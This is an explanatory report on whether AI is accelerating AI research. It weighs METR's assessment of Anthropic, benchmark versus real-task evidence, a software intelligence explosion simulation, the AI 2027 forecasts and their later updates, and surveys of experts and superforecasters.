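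By mid-2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its products and systems, Tom's Hardware reports. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code as in 2021–2025. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

When code takes less effort to write, people write more of it for less important purposes, such as a tool that saves someone ten minutes. AI may also use more lines than a person would for the same job. Besides code, research needs ideas, experiments and decisions about what the results mean. If writing code took 40% of a researcher's time and AI reduced that to zero, the researcher would finish only 1.67 times as much work.

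The code figures are still some evidence that AI is useful. In a July METR note, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions, eight times as much code implies that coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive. But the company as a whole could gain less.

Anthropic also reports two results that don't depend on volume. On the hardest and least specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. In an internal test of speeding up training code, the best result rose from about 3 times the original speed in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. These are large improvements in skills needed for AI research. The speedup doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its models 52 times as fast, though, since engineers have presumably already optimized the code for its largest training runs.

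### What readers can't check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers can see the benchmark trend, but not most of the figures behind the attribution to AI or the analysis of possible bottlenecks. They have to trust METR's judgment on the questions with the least public evidence. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's staff disagreed about some of that judgment.

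Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible, particularly because OpenAI has published much more about its own research.

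There is some reason to trust METR. It takes no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it access to their models, and it disagreed with Anthropic's public risk report. In August, Benzinga (2026) reported Anthropic's view that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR reviewed the public and private versions of the risk report and found that the public one understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

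### Real tasks and discoveries

Naam's strongest evidence against rapid automation comes from OpenAI and Google, which have both published how often their models succeed at real internal tasks of different lengths. Naam calculates that the models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faulty tools.

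Benchmarks suggest much longer task lengths than data from OpenAI and Google do. On METR's tests in early 2026, Claude Mythos Preview could complete four-hour tasks with 80% reliability. As a rule of thumb, this time horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Naam extrapolates from this rule and gets task lengths 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's.

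Part of the gap comes from how people measure task length. METR uses the time that generally skilled programmers need, and an expert in the field might be as much as ten times faster. Correcting for the full factor of ten would leave a gap of about three- or fourfold. Naam blames the messiness of real work, since benchmark designers tend to choose tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong.

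If real tasks lagged behind benchmarks by a constant factor of 32, AI would reach any given task length five doublings later but improve just as fast. Naam's more important finding is that the gap is growing. OpenAI's real task lengths rose much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. That is a short period, and researchers may have given the models harder tasks of the same length as they grew more confident in them. Still, the growing gap is a good reason not to treat a benchmark trend as a measure of how much research AI can do alone.

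The data on real tasks don't refute METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic. METR attributes the acceleration mainly to AI assistance, and an assistant that needs a new instruction every 15 minutes can still save a researcher a lot of time. The data are stronger evidence against the idea that AI is close to running the whole process.

Counting discoveries would avoid some problems with both benchmarks and code. In *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, an August note from METR, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had sped up discovery. A discovery is a finished result, so an employee can't inflate the count by writing more code or feeling more productive. But these records can mislead if AI makes people search harder for one kind of result. They also cover only part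 of what goes into better AI.

According to Pachocki, OpenAI's models have since solved one open mathematical problem after another, starting once their loss reached about 0.76. He thinks a similar surge in pretraining research is plausible, but concedes that it relies more on experiments. A mathematical proof needs no training run, so fast progress in mathematics shows that AI can make discoveries, but not how quickly it can improve itself.

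### Does the speed-up feed on itself?

Anthropic and OpenAI both use current AI models to build the next ones, so a feedback loop exists. It is unclear whether the loop is strong enough to keep accelerating without a growing supply of people and chips from outside.

The pace of progress can double even if the loop's strength, s, is below the threshold of 1. By the formula 1/(1 − s), a strength of 0.5 is enough. If METR's figures are right and AI has raised Anthropic's pace from 1.18 to 1.9, progress is about 1.6 times as fast, which corresponds to a strength of about 0.38, well below the threshold. This calculation assumes that the loop has reached a steady strength, but it may still be getting stronger.

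METR saw no sign that major bottlenecks in algorithms, data, or computing power for training and experiments would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It concluded that there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration. This counts against the view that a shortage of experiments is about to halt self-improvement. But METR isn't confident in its conclusion, and its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Even without bottlenecks, progress could continue at a steady, faster pace rather than keep accelerating.

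The graphs don't yet show whether the pace is steady or rising. Fitting two straight lines assumes that the pace changed once and then stayed the same. Anthropic's estimates of its speed-up rose from at least 1.5 with Opus 5.5 to 1.7 with Haiku 5.5, and METR then found 1.9. But all three lie within METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the increase could easily be noise.

Better evidence would be a slope that kept getting steeper over several generations of models while staff and computing power grew no faster than before. Three unreleased models in about four months are too few to show this, and checking it would also require the figures on inputs that Anthropic has kept private.

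## Forecasts and surveys of how fast and how far

Forecasters have tried to combine the evidence on returns, bottlenecks and limits into probabilities and dates. Some build simulations, while others survey experts and skilled forecasters.

### A simulation with a speed and a ceiling

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulate how fast and how far software could improve after AI takes over all research at an AI company. They define this as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labor by 900. The simulation then holds the company's computing power constant, so all further progress comes from software.

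The simulation has four inputs:

- **Initial speed-up:** how much faster software improves as soon as AI does all the research. The range is 2 to 32 times, with a middle value of 8.
- **Returns to research (r):** 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2.
- **Distance to the limits of software:** 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, with a middle value of 11. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this is equivalent to 11 years of AI progress.
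- **Effect of extra labor (q):** 0.15 to 0.6, with a middle value of 0.3. At 0.3, twice as many AI researchers make progress 2^0.3, or 1.23, times as fast.

Each doubling of software takes 2^(q(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. With every doubling, r falls by the same amount until it reaches zero at the limit. Progress therefore starts to slow once r drops below 1, and eventually stops.

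Davidson and Houlden assume that software was doubling every three months before full automation, and that it accounted for half of AI progress. With the middle values, a run goes roughly like this:

1. The initial speed-up shortens the first doubling from three months to 11 days.
2. The doublings get shorter until, almost five months in, they take between eight and nine days. By then r has fallen to 1.
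3. The doublings get longer again. By the end of the first year there have been about 35 of them, which is equivalent to 4.4 years of AI progress.
4. The second year adds only about 1.4 years' worth of progress, although software is still only a little over halfway to its limit, measured in doublings.

In this run the ceiling slows progress long before software gets near it, because r starts falling immediately. Davidson and Houlden say this assumption could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might stay high until software is within a factor of ten of its limit, or they might collapse much earlier.

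Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with inputs drawn at random from the four ranges. In about 60% of the runs, at least three years of AI progress fit into one year, and in about 20% at least ten years did. For comparison, it took three years to go from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT. They don't expect 30 years of progress in one year without a major change in how AI works, because software would need room to improve by 30 orders of magnitude.

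They call the effect of extra labor less important than the other three inputs, which they don't rank. Their equations make it easy to compare all four. The table shows how much progress the first year brings when one input moves to the end of its range and the others keep their middle values:

| Input | Years of progress at the low end | Years of progress at the high end |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research | 1.0 | 11 (the limit) |
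| Initial speed-up | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| Distance to the limits | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| Effect of extra labor | 4.3 | 4.5 |

The returns to research matter most, followed by the initial speed-up. Davidson and Houlden consider the distance to the limits especially uncertain, but it affects the first year much less than it affects how far progress eventually goes.

The two most important inputs are also partly guesswork. To get their middle value of r, Davidson and Houlden start with the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, raise it to 4 and then lower it to 1.2. One of their sources for the initial speed-up is a survey of five researchers, whose estimates for overall AI progress ranged from 2 to 20 times.

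Davidson and Houlden point out that weaker AI systems will already have found many of the easy improvements before full automation, so the main version probably overstates the explosion. But in a variant that includes this earlier period, the chance of fitting ten years of progress into one rises to 32%, probably because the variant starts with higher returns and more room for improvement. The main version also holds computing power constant, which makes its estimates too low, since companies would probably keep buying chips.

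### Counting the years people would need

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, told a detailed story in which AI becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. A supplement by Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), *Takeoff Forecast*, explains the timing. They estimated how long human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next without help from AI and without more computing power for training. They then estimated how much AI would speed up the work.

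The forecast assumes that a superhuman coder, which matches the best human programmers in AI research but is much faster and cheaper, arrives in March 2027:

| Next milestone | Time people would need | Speed-up from AI during the step | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher, as good as the best human one | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no time at all | 5 to 25 times | July 2027 |
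| Superintelligent AI researcher, vastly better than the best human one | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence, vastly better than people at every cognitive task | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | April 2028 |

The middle estimates add up to 118 years of human research, which AI would complete in 13 months. The result depends heavily on the speed-ups. The last step alone would take almost four years at 25 times the human pace, less than five months at 250 times, and about two and a half weeks at 2,000 times.

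Kokotajlo and Lifland were extremely uncertain about the last step. Their 80% interval for the time people would need to complete it runs from 2.4 years to a million years. Their median date for the arrival of superintelligence is April 2028, but the interval runs from June 2027 to after 2100, so the median gives very little information on its own.

By a rough calculation, Davidson and Houlden's simulation gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion faster than the median forecast in *AI 2027*. The two forecasts aren't fully independent, because Davidson and Houlden used some of the *AI 2027* team's speed-up estimates to choose their own.

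In December 2025 the same group replaced this method with the *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025), which simulates how AI improves at coding and at "research taste", or choosing good experiments and learning from the results. The model also includes growth in computing power, which the earlier forecast left out.

The new model made a self-sustaining explosion look less likely than it did in the *AI 2027* forecast. In *AI 2027*, each doubling of AI's effect on the speed of research took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the one before when research taste is the only thing improving. The doublings still get shorter in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they shorten at least as quickly as in *AI 2027*. After adjusting for factors outside the model, Eli Lifland put the chance of going from fully automated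 coding to superintelligence at 30% within one year and 60% within three.

The expected start of the process moved even more. With Lifland's median settings, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 and the new one in December 2031. About two of those five years came from lowering the estimated effect of AI on research before coding is fully automated. The old model did not account for software getting harder to improve, and it had a bug that exaggerated AI's early contribution. These changes to the model shifted the forecast more than new evidence about AI did.

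### How the dates have moved since

The forecasts moved earlier again during 2026. The AI Futures Project now forecasts the arrival of the automated coder, an AI system that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. According to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for it moved from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. By August 2026, his median had moved to November 2027.

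Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave these dates for the automated coder:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These three people work together and use the same model, but their 90% dates are up to 40 years apart. They agree much more about how soon the automated coder could arrive than about how long it might take if something goes wrong.

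A simple version of their calculation shows how much the date for an automated coder depends on the estimate of AI's current speed-up. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain would then rise from 1 to 19 in about 21 months, giving a date of May 2028. If programmers were only 1.2 times as fast, the top of the range from a METR study that Kokotajlo considered, the date would be almost a year later.

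In August, AI Futures Project also checked *AI 2027* against events and judged that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. The speed-up of research was further behind, partly because the group had lowered its estimate of how large the speed-up was when the scenario began. Kokotajlo and colleagues have also clarified that 2027 was their most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

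METR's November report on Anthropic changed this assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from the report that AI progress at Anthropic was 1.7 times its historical rate. On this measure, the company was five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

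All the forecasters in the group now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows AI down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

Lifland and colleagues reached these dates using several methods, whose results range from February 2027 to mid-2028. The methods share inputs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be. Some rely on METR's estimates, and others on Anthropic employees' reports of their own productivity, which METR considers very weak evidence. Lifland and colleagues also mention a new toy model by Tom Davidson, which predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if software progress alone can sustain an intelligence explosion.

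The figure of 1.7 is uncertain. METR's range for the whole acceleration is 1.3 to 3, so if AI accounts for 80% of it, AI alone would make progress 1.24 to 2.6 times as fast. The low end falls within the speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times that Ryan Greenblatt had expected for this year, as reported by thezvi.

Other informed people interpret the same evidence differently. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and suspects some people are overreacting. He also reports that Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon. Naam thinks forecasts like these greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research because they extrapolate from benchmarks.

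These forecasts add little independent evidence about the returns to research or the limits of software, because they rely on the same studies as everyone else for both. They are useful mainly because they commit people to numbers that can turn out wrong. METR's report counted against the August model because the model had assigned a low probability to such a result in advance. Forecasts of how far AI could go are much harder to test, because nobody will learn where the ceiling is until progress approaches it.

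### What panels expect

Larger surveys avoid relying on one small group, but the answers depend heavily on the wording. AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics by the research group AI Impacts, in which the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every possible task and 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable. A machine that outperformed people at every task could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents hadn't thought the question through. The answers also changed a lot depending on whether the survey asked for the probability by a given year or the year for a given probability.

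METR (2025) asked more directly about acceleration in a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute. The participants were eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. They estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least the same factor as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. If it grew tenfold a year over those six years, that factor would be a million.

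The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups thought improvements made after the main training run were the part of AI progress most likely to accelerate, and that faster growth in physical computing power was unlikely.

These numbers are much lower than Davidson and Houlden's 60% for a similar threefold acceleration, but they don't necessarily conflict. Davidson and Houlden assume AI already does all the research, while the pilot's figures include the chance that this won't happen in time. Someone who accepted the 60% and saw no other route to such an acceleration would reach 20% by giving full automation a one-in-three chance of coming soon enough, or 8% by giving it about a one-in-eight chance.

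The participants also said how their forecasts would change if AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median would rise from 8% to 18%, while the experts' would hardly move, from 20% to 20.5%. METR concludes that such a result would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. But there were so few participants that one or two different answers could have moved either median considerably. The rejected papers from the six-day shadow evaluations suggest that Claude Opus 4.8 was still far from outperforming human researchers on month-long projects.

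By contrast, both groups agreed that they would learn little if AI beat people on RE-Bench, a set of day-long AI research tasks, because many of them already expected that by 2027.

The two groups disagreed far more about what an acceleration would do to the world. METR asked about four extreme events, such as global energy use doubling or halving in a year. For every event, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration of AI, but the gap didn't close. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AI could do almost anything people can. The superforecasters were split on that, and they expected physical obstacles and human intervention to prevent the most extreme effects.
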